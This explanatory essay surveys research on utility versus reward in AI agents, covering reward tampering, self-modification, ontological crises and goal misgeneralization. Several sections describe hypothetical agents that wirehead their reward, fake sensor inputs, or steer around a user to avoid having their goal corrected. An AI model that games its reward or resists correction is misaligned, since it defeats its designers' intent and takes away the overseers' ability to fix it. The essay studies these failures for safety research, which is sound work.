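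When the robot decides today whether to hang the photograph, it has good evidence that the neglected plant would probably die. The photograph will change what the camera shows tomorrow, but it can't change the evidence the robot uses to decide today.

A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* asked whether you would kill someone for $100 if a drug would then erase your memory of it and you could never find out. Someone who cares only about their own future experience has a reason to accept. Most people would refuse because they know now that a person would die, even if they wouldn't know it later.

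Defenders of the objection can answer that people who die for others do it for the great satisfaction they expect in their last moments. De Blanc doubts that a human brain could fit a lifetime's worth of satisfaction into so short a time.

The objection identifies a real limit. An agent cannot act differently in two possible worlds that would give it the same evidence whatever it did, however much it cares about the difference between them. Hibbard concedes that a utility function would ideally apply to the actual state of the environment, and that the agent has to use its model instead.

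### Three ways to judge a changed self

Hibbard's two steps determine what an agent scores. If the agent can modify itself, its designer must also decide whether the agent scores with its present utility function or the one it will have later. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function or the policy that the agent will use from the next step on.

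One example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function returns the latest reward. The program discovers that, because of a bug in the text interface, a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

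Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on acting as its present policy dictates, whatever changes it makes to itself.
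- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that its future actions will follow from whatever policy or utility function it has by then.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the program averages 0.6 per move when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care, and that γ is 0.9. A steady score of x per move is then worth x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x. Counting from the next move, the options are worth:

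| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it with "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command because its later self will rate every position highly. The realistic agent doesn't send it, because it predicts that its later self would play badly, and it judges that play by its current utility function. The ignorant agent doesn't account for the command's effect on its play, so it has no preference about sending it.

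Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, changing its utility function to one that always returns 1 is an optimal policy in every environment, since no policy can be worth more than 1 / (1 − γ). The agent might then act only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, but it might also be indifferent to being switched off. They also prove that an ignorant agent may or may not modify itself. Such an agent could damage itself by accident.

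A realistic agent may also rewrite itself, for example to run faster. By the theorem, if its first policy is optimal, then every policy it adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function in every situation it reaches. Hibbard had proved the weaker result that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. His result would also hold for an ignorant agent, but only because of the rule that it doesn't modify itself when changing and staying the same are equally good.

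Hibbard's 2013 note gives a human example of realistic judgment. He avoids methamphetamine because he predicts that addiction would change his motives, and that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He might not regret the change once addicted, but he judges that future by what he cares about now.

The theorem for realistic agents assumes that they can predict the effects of changing themselves, and that such changes don't directly alter the percepts they receive. It also has a large gap, which Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote. A realistic version of the chess program would keep reward as its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it would alter the chessboard program to report a win after every move.

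### Faking the inputs to a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can defeat its designer's scoring. The reward usually comes from a computer program, the "implemented reward function", which takes in information about the world and outputs a reward. The agent may tamper with this program or feed it false information. A self-driving car would be feeding it false information if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

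Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds, and its task is to bring only diamonds to a goal area. In the version with false inputs, the agent and the reward function receive a view of only four squares near the agent, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. An agent that maximizes reward fills all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

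One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, the designer could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, takes one step right, and stops. These moves push the real diamond into place. But a designer who already knows the right moves could simply program them.

The other remedy, Hibbard's, is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs as input instead of the camera image. The agent knows that it added the fake diamonds, so its beliefs can still record where the real one is. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. It can also fail when the agent's way of representing the world changes. If "probably a diamond" was stored as (0.9, 0.1) and a new model stores it as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite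 of what it did before.

### Changing the reward function

In the other version of the grid, the reward for each kind of object can be 1 or −1. Stepping on one special square flips the reward for diamonds, and stepping on another flips the reward for rocks. The designer has made a mistake, so at first the agent is rewarded for rocks. A user stands on the agent's route and corrects the error if the agent passes through the user's square.

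| Situation | Reward per diamond in the goal area | Reward per rock in the goal area |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 1 |
| After the user's correction | 1 | −1 |
| After the agent tampers | 1 | 1 |

A standard reinforcement learner sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. It scores each future with the reward function that will be in place at the time, as a hedonistic agent does.

The remedy is to score predicted states with the reward function the agent has now, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization. They suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem and propose this solution. An earlier paper, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describes how it works: the agent simulates the states that each policy would probably lead to, and runs the current reward function on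 them. If R(s, θ) is the reward for state s under settings θ, then at time k the agent stops maximizing the first of these sums and maximizes the second:

R(s₍ₖ₊₁₎, θ₍ₖ₊₁₎) + R(s₍ₖ₊₂₎, θ₍ₖ₊₂₎) + …

R(s₍ₖ₊₁₎, θₖ) + R(s₍ₖ₊₂₎, θₖ) + …

The score no longer includes future settings. The literature calls R a reward function, but an agent that applies R to predicted states of the world is a utility maximizer in the sense used here.

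Everitt and colleagues recommend combining the two remedies because each leaves a problem that the other addresses. A robot that applied its current reward function to camera images would still hang the photograph, while one that scored hidden states with whatever function it would have later might change that function.

### An agent that resists correction

Future settings can still affect the second sum indirectly, by influencing what the agent will do. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that don't, and the two kinds behave very differently in the grid.

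An agent that foresees changes to its goal is the realistic agent described earlier. It values rocks now, and it predicts that meeting the user would lead it to fetch diamonds and clear the rocks away, which is bad by its present standard. So it walks around the user, leaves the special squares alone, and gathers rocks. It doesn't tamper with its reward function in the ordinary sense, but it prevents the user from fixing that function.

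An agent that ignores such changes plans as though it will keep collecting rocks whatever happens to the settings. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it takes the direct route, and the user corrects it. It then gathers diamonds, as the designer intended.

The plant-keeping robot would face the same choice if its owner decided to empty the pot for new seeds and wanted to change the robot's utility function to match. By its present function, watering is worth 0.9. A robot that foresees the change expects to empty the pot afterwards, so letting her change the function is worth 0 and stopping her is worth 0.9. A robot that ignores the change expects 0.9 either way. It lets her change the function and then empties the pot.

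This second robot reasons like the ignorant agent of 2016. Its indifference seemed like a defect in the earlier paper because it left the agent free to damage itself, but here it leaves the owner in control. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that does not plan for changes to its reward function may also waste effort, such as by spending an hour bringing rocks to the goal area and the next hour taking them out. It also won't seek out a user who has a correction to make.

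A realistic agent can cause trouble even if its first utility function contains no mistakes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already noted that a realistic agent will want to stop learning if its utility function changes as it learns what people want. It may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

Another approach treats what the user provides as evidence about a fixed goal, as Dewey's value learners do. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can to learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds. A different agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Neither agent gains by changing the user's answer about what to collect, but either might gain by getting that answer sooner. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that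 forcefully interrogates the user. An agent with wrong assumptions about how users express their wishes could also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

One proposal combines this approach with deliberate ignorance. The agent would learn about its goal from the user, but would plan as though the learning process could never change. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch off that process and set the reward function directly, and the agent would have no reason to interfere.

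## When the world-model changes: utility and ontology, 2011 to 2020

Hibbard's design scores the hidden states in an agent's world-model, but the agent has to learn that model and may later replace it with a better one. Suppose the plant-keeping robot starts with a model in which a plant is either alive or dead, and its designer gives "alive" a utility of 1. The robot then learns a more detailed model that includes dormant bulbs, cuttings rooting in water, and trunks that are mostly dead wood, but has no variable for "alive". It can now predict what will happen to its plant more accurately, but it can't score those predictions because its utility function is defined over a variable that the new model lacks.

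A reward maximizer doesn't have this problem. Its percepts keep the same format whatever it comes to believe about plants, and the reward is still a number in the latest percept.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines what happens when an agent adopts a new model that lacks the things its goal refers to. In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

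De Blanc saw that a utility function over percepts, like AIXI's, would avoid an ontological crisis, but he rejected it because an agent with such a function may manipulate its reward signal.

People have such crises too. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her preferences. Someone who gave to the poor because God commanded it might stop giving, or might find that she cares about the poor anyway, and her loss of faith doesn't determine which.

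### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's method translates from the new model to the old one. The utility function only accepts old states, so the agent has to express each new state in old terms before it can score it. A map φ does this. It need not pick a single old state, and usually gives a probability for each. The utility of a new state n is then

U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o. If φ treats a dormant bulb as "alive" with probability 0.7 and "dead" with probability 0.3, the bulb has a utility of 0.7.

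The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on how the two models work, not on what anyone has named their states. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action changes the state with known probabilities and each state produces observations with known probabilities. Alongside φ he used a second map, from old states to new ones, and looked for the pair of maps that lets each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible:

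- Translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly.
- Do the same in the other direction, using the new model to predict what the old one would.
- With the help of the maps, each model should also reproduce the other's predictions about what the agent will sense.

De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and used a computer to search for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

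### A corridor with an extra place

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The best map found in ten searches matches the new ends with the old ends and divides the new middle place almost equally between the two old interior places. The table shows this map, with places numbered from the left, and the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for another possible goal.

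| Place in new model | Place in old model, according to φ | Utility if the goal was "right end" | Utility if the goal was "two steps from the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's goal carries over unchanged. This makes sense because the right end looks different from everywhere else, so a map that matched it with another place would predict the wrong observations.

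The translation fails for the other goal, which was to reach the place two steps from the right end. In the old corridor, that was place 2. Under the translated utility function, the agent goes to place 2 of the new corridor, which is three steps from the right end. The old place 2 was also one step from the left end, and the old utility function recorded only that the place was worth 1, not why, so no map built from the structure of the two models could recover the designer's reason.

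De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true for the two ends of the five-place corridor, but translating the middle place this way gives only a 28% probability of being in the middle and about 36% for each of the neighbouring places.

He presented the method as ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It works only for finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors are replaced. An agent with new sensors would have percepts in a new format, so even a reward maximizer avoids the crisis only while its reward channel stays the same.

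In practice, de Blanc expected a designer to write the utility function for one comprehensible model and translate it into a family of other models before turning the agent on. The translation would cover only the models the designer had thought to include.

### The glider problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky reduced the difficulty to a toy problem. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all change together according to a few fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Yudkowsky asked how to specify an agent that behaves as though it wants gliders but is free to model its universe in any terms. The designer may assume unlimited computing power. He described the problem as unsolved.

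Anyone who can see the grid can count the gliders. But the programs that AIXI considers may describe the same grid differently, one as cells, another as a list of moving shapes, and a third in a form that no person would recognize. The designer knows only that each program ends by predicting a percept, and so can easily make the agent maximize any function of its percepts but cannot write a count of gliders into the formula.

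*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) tries to define a glider maximizer that doesn't assume it lives in the Game of Life. The paper represents every possible universe as an infinite string of bits and fixes one way to read each string as a history of the grid. A string gets a higher utility if many cells obey the rules of the game and many of those cells contain gliders. The agent averages this utility over all strings, giving more weight to those that short programs produce. It is supposed to look for the Game of Life anywhere in the physical universe and make gliders there.

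A commenter objected that the game might exist in our universe only as software on a computer, and that most of the work would then be specifying how to recognize it. A search for short programs would probably find the laws of physics, without a separate level of description for cells and gliders. Even if it found several levels, they might not be the ones people use.

### Rewards that no one perceives

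Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, approached the problem through learning theory. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result. Kosoy still uses the word "reward" for what Alice is trying to increase, although Alice doesn't receive it, so Alice is a utility maximizer in the sense used here.

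Kosoy shows that learning can be impossible if rewards are attached to hidden states, which is the obvious way to model Alice and the approach Kaelbling and colleagues took. For example, an agent might have two actions and face two hidden states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Under one hypothesis the first action leads to the better state, and under the other hypothesis the second action does. Because the agent's observation is always the same, an agent that starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely will always think so, and every action will have an expected reward of 0.5. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 1 every time.

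The two states have different rewards, although no experiment could distinguish them. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence affects nothing else in the world.

The repair is to define a state by its observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies, for every action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that would follow. If two hidden states give the same probabilities of observations for every possible course of action, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. Kosoy adds a condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If no experiment can distinguish a state from a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of their rewards. The reward must also vary continuously, so that differences that would appear only in the very distant future barely affect it.

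She then proves that every reward function of this kind corresponds to some experiment. The agent could carry out the experiment, stop after a finite time, and get an estimate of the reward that is correct on average for the state in which it began. It need not do so, and may have good reason not to. In her example, an AI that wants paperclips is outside a closed box and can use levers to control machinery that shapes scrap metal inside. The AI can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the metal. It can look occasionally to learn what the levers do, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to make paperclips and keep them.

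Kosoy's reward functions avoid de Blanc's crisis because every model that predicts observations automatically assigns an instrumental state to each of its hidden states. The reward function would still apply if the robot replaced its whole theory of plants, because the format of actions and observations stays fixed. That fixed format also protects a reward maximizer, but Kosoy's agent does not have to want any particular observation.

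A designer would still need to write such a function. Most people would start from a particular model, with plants or paperclips in it. Kosoy left open how best to extend a function from one model to all the others, and she did not know whether de Blanc's translation would meet her conditions.

Death is also difficult to handle in Kosoy's framework. A robot bodyguard might reasonably step in front of a bullet to save its client. The simplest way to represent the robot's destruction is a special observation that repeats forever. But then every way of being destroyed is the same instrumental state, with the same reward, whether or not the client survives. Kosoy suggests several workarounds, each with drawbacks.

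### Utility without complete worlds

Hibbard and de Blanc ask what a utility function should take as its input. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that one popular answer is wrong. He calls it "reductive utility", and it makes three assumptions:

- A possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, down to the quarks or whatever else is fundamental.
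- A rational agent's preferences are a function that gives each such world a number.
- That function is computable.

On this view, an agent that values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in a description of quarks. It also has to change that function whenever physicists revise their account of what is fundamental.

Demski shows that the third assumption excludes some simple goals, even though an agent would seem to have no use for a utility function it can't calculate. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button, whatever the day, and −10 if you never do. We can write a world as a string with a 1 on the day you press the button and 0 on every other day. A program that computes the utility of a world can read any finite amount of the string before it answers. If it answers −10 after a million zeros, it will be wrong about the world in which you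 press the button on the next day. If it keeps reading until it finds a 1, it will never give an answer for the world in which you never press the button.

Someone who accepts reductive utility can welcome this result, because the excluded goal lets you put off pressing the button each day without penalty, even though you lose if you never press it. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* had already proposed banning such goals. Under its rule, if a series of histories gets closer and closer to some final history, the final one may not suddenly score lower than the rest. Histories in which you press the button later and later approach the one in which you never press it, so the rule forbids scoring that one lower.

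Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In their theory, the agent assigns probabilities and values to events, which are propositions it can think about, such as "the plant is alive" or "I never press the button". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not". The theory doesn't need complete worlds, which would be events so specific that nothing could be added to them, and it gives tables and chairs the same standing as quarks.

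The values must fit together. If an event E can happen with or without A, then

V(E) = [V(E and A) × P(E and A) + V(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E)

The value of an event is the average of the values of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Say the robot gives "alive" a value of 10 and then learns that living plants are either growing or dormant, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Values of 11 for growing and 6 for dormant would be consistent with the original value, because 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.

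The agent with the button can also act without computing the utility of a whole world. It needs only the probability that it will ever press the button, which it updates each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it never will, ¼ that it will on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. The expected utility of its future is then 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever will falls to ⅓ and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to ⅕ and −6. The agent presses the button because pressing it now is worth 10.

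Demski prefers a looser theory based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims that the agent hasn't had time to prove or disprove. Such an agent may revise its values in any way, as long as nobody can easily exploit them to make it lose money. He admits that if delay brings some benefit, this agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

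### What the replies left standing

Kosoy wrote the most thorough reply, in comments on Demski's essay. She agrees that ontology is a real problem but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution. The theory doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how observations should change their values. In the example of the dormant plants, values of 10 and 10 or 12 and 2 would fit the formula as well as 11 and 6, so the theory requires the robot's values to be consistent but doesn't determine what they should now be.

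She also argues that a utility function doesn't have to be about quarks. It can include its own model of what a person is, for instance, and anything that fits the model counts as a person. The agent can then learn from physics how people behave in more detail, without changing what the utility function is about.

On computability, she doubts that anyone needs goals like the one about the button, and she gives a case in which switching to events doesn't help. Someone picks a computer program at random at the start, and the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. You can find out what happens on any given day by running the program. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can compute. Whether Demski's approach makes such a goal manageable therefore depends on what else the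 agent believes.

Kosoy also points out that such goals may leave an agent with no best policy, which is why Wyeth and Hutter required continuity. They still intend to study a larger class of utility functions that is even harder to compute.

Demski answered that people move between ways of seeing the world that no single model captures, such as one in which individuals only want their own happiness and another in which people and things have good or bad energy. Reconciling the values in the two takes philosophical work, which may never be finished. Kosoy saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rational agents should do that work. She would treat human preferences as changing over time in ways an AI has to learn.

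In later comments, Demski conceded that he had run several separate points together and set up a "false dichotomy". He wrote that he had shown there is a plausible alternative to one particular view of utility functions. That assessment seems fair, because his argument is against utility functions over complete physical descriptions, which neither Hibbard nor de Blanc had proposed.

### Goals that carry over

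Kosoy's own later answer is to fix the ontology once, at a level that no discovery in physics could change. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes agents whose goals concern which computations the universe runs. Hypotheses may differ in their physical states, but each has consequences for which computations run. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and plans for the worst of them.

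Kosoy explained the motive in a podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). An agent like AIXI describes everything from its own point of view. If someone throws a towel over its camera, it can seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, because "all pixels black" is a very simple condition on its percepts. A physicist would find this absurd, since nothing is special about that camera. Kosoy's agents instead describe the universe from outside and then search it for places where their own code is running.

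In the original theory, the agent could never rule out that every computation was running somewhere. Because it planned for the worst case, it could not usefully aim to prevent any computation, such as one that amounts to someone suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) removes this limitation. Ogren also notes that it is easy to define when two of these agents have the same goal, because all their goals are about the same set of computations. However, the designer has to describe everything of value as a computation, which may work better for minds than for objects such as pot plants.

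Researchers have also studied which concepts carry over when a model changes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation between two models of a person's beliefs that must leave the person's evaluations unchanged. De Blanc had instead matched the models' predictions and derived the utilities from that match.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must fully explain the connection between the two parts, so that once you know the variable, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when someone could work out her variable from either part alone.

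If Alice's variable can be determined from either part alone, then both parts contain that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain the information too. Conversely, Bob could use one of the parts itself as his hidden variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless her variable can be determined from each part.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knew the bias would have, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority Carol noted, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

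Their standard example of such a variable is the temperature of a gas, which is also what de Blanc's agent cared about. Any one region of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of distant regions are nearly independent. A quantum model that predicts those regions equally well and explains what they have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if it never refers to atoms, so de Blanc's agent could in principle keep its goal.

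The robot would still have to find the temperature in the new model, and the theorem doesn't explain how. Many concepts may also not meet the theorem's conditions. A brown leaf isn't enough to tell whether a plant is alive, so whether "alive" carries over to the new model could depend on which parts of the plant the robot compares.

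## Reward as a cause of goals, 2019 to 2022

Hibbard, Dewey and de Blanc all imagined a designer who writes an objective into an agent and must make sure that it refers to the right thing. Engineers who train a neural network usually choose a reward instead, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network earns more of that reward. The question for such systems is which objective, if any, the training produces.

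### How a reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust a policy's parameters after seeing how its actions turned out. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action a in situation s, receives a reward R, and changes its parameters θ by this rule:

new θ = old θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action, and α is a step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last factor, the gradient of log π, makes that action more likely. The reward only scales the step, so a large reward makes the action much more likely next time, a small one makes it slightly more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

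Say the plant-keeping robot can water the plant, do nothing or hang the photograph, and has one parameter for each option. The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its parameter. All three parameters start at 0, and α is 1. The robot happens to water the plant, the camera shows green, and the reward is 1. The rule adds 2/3 to the parameter for watering and subtracts 1/3 from each of the other two.

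| Option | Chance of a green image | Probability at the start | Probability after one rewarded watering | Average first change to the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.58 | +0.07 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Hang the photograph | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.21 | +0.10 |

The photograph would have brought a reward, but it became less likely because the training rule uses only the reward for the action the robot took. The policy also does not need to receive the reward as an input. R appears in the training rule, while the policy chooses actions from its parameters and whatever observations the designer gives it. If someone switched off both the reward and the training, the robot would keep behaving as before.

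The last column averages over the robot's possible first actions. On average, the rule changes an option's parameter by the option's probability times the difference between its average reward and the overall average of 0.7. The photograph's parameter increases the most, so a robot that keeps trying all three options will tend to end up hanging the photograph. So what the robot learns depends on what it tries as well as on the reward. Even a robot that learns to hang the photograph may have only a habit of doing so, since its three parameters don't represent rewards or plants.

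A designer can choose to make the reward an input to the agent. This would be like people having a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased the number of their descendants. They would probably get better at judging which actions have that effect. But they might also come to want the light itself, and later discover they could turn it on by tampering with whatever controls it.

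### Optimized for one thing, optimizing for another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what, if anything, it optimizes for. People have optimized bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't optimize for anything itself. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

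The learning algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible parameters. Programmers choose its criterion, called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. A network that the algorithm produces may also be an optimizer, for instance if it has learned to compare plans before acting. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta", and call its criterion the mesa-objective, or learned objective. Training, rather than the programmers, determines this objective by finding one that performs well.

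Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution, which roughly selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, simply carry out behaviours that evolution has selected. People make plans, but few of those plans are meant to spread their genes, and some people decide to have no children. If spreading their genes were people's goal, far more of them would donate sperm or eggs. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny and use it mainly to explain their concepts.

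The distinction splits the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means making the learned objective match the base objective. If the robot's owner wants a living plant but rewards green images, she has an outer alignment problem. If she rewards the plant's survival but the robot learns to pursue moist soil, she has an inner alignment problem.

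Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the one that a system appears to pursue. Even a bottle cap can be said to pursue the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap, so every system has a behavioural objective, and they therefore define optimizers by their internal workings. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is hard to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing what one looks like inside. The drawback is that researchers in 2019 had no reliable way to look inside a network and find its objective. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

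The standard example is a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door it meets in training is red. Its designers then put it in mazes with blue doors, where some other objects are red. Three things might happen:

- It goes to the blue doors.
- It breaks down in the unfamiliar mazes and walks into walls.
- It finds its way skilfully to the red objects.

The reward during training was the same in all three cases, so we can't predict from the reward alone which will happen. An agent that walks into walls has lost its abilities and will probably achieve little. An agent that heads for red objects still has its abilities but uses them for something its designers didn't want. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on the training data.

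### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this kind of failure in real agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

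Langosco and colleagues used a policy-gradient method to train a neural network to play a video game. The network received only the pixels on the screen as input and got a reward of 10 for each coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the tests, it was at a random place that the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

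*CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, in which the agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels. However, a character often hits the coin by accident on its way to the right, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

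When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The 2023 work tried a method called ACE, in which the agent kept learning in the test levels without receiving reward information. The ACE agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

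These remedies work when designers know, or can show the agent, how its new surroundings will differ from the old ones. In CoinRun that was easy, because the designers had moved the coin themselves. A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles the maze with red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape.

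The CoinRun agent's goal is harder to identify. Langosco and colleagues call its behaviour goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its actions look more like the pursuit of some other reward than like a policy nobody optimized. This definition tests only behaviour, so it identifies a behavioural objective and not a learned one. Several objectives, such as moving right or moving towards a tall wall, could fit the same behaviour, though further tests favoured moving right. One component of the network chose actions and another estimated future reward to guide the training. They had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be wrong to look for a single learned objective.

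The experiment also doesn't rule out that the agent wanted reward, since an agent that wanted reward and had learned to expect it at the right-hand end would also run past the coin. Cohen describes chess programs this way, as believing that reward comes from winning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to let the agent find out where the reward now was and see whether it changed course as a result.

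### Two meanings of "utility versus reward"

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* also wrote an informal introduction to its argument, based on a 2019 talk. It summed up the argument with the slogan that utility is not reward, using "utility" loosely for whatever goal a trained system pursues. A reader called this wording unfortunate because the same contrast already distinguished agents that maximize utility from agents that maximize reward, as in Dewey's 2011 paper on value learners. The author replied that he had only wanted friendlier words than "mesa-objective" and "base objective", and that the two distinctions seemed very similar.

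Another reader thought they were different and separated three levels:

- The reward that shapes the agent. For people, this is genetic fitness.
- A signal inside the agent that serves as a proxy for that reward, such as pleasure.
- The goal the agent ends up pursuing, such as the values a person would settle on after long reflection. These might have nothing to do with pleasure or fitness.

The distinction between base and learned objectives separates genetic fitness from the other two levels, which are pleasure and the goals that people reach on reflection. The distinction between reward maximizers and utility maximizers mostly separates those two from each other. Because the distinctions divide the levels differently, the reader could give an example of every combination.

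| | Utility maximizer | Reward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the base objective | A paperclip maximizer built from scratch | A simple agent trained by reinforcement learning |
| Pursues a learned objective | A person who acts on values settled by reflection | A rat |

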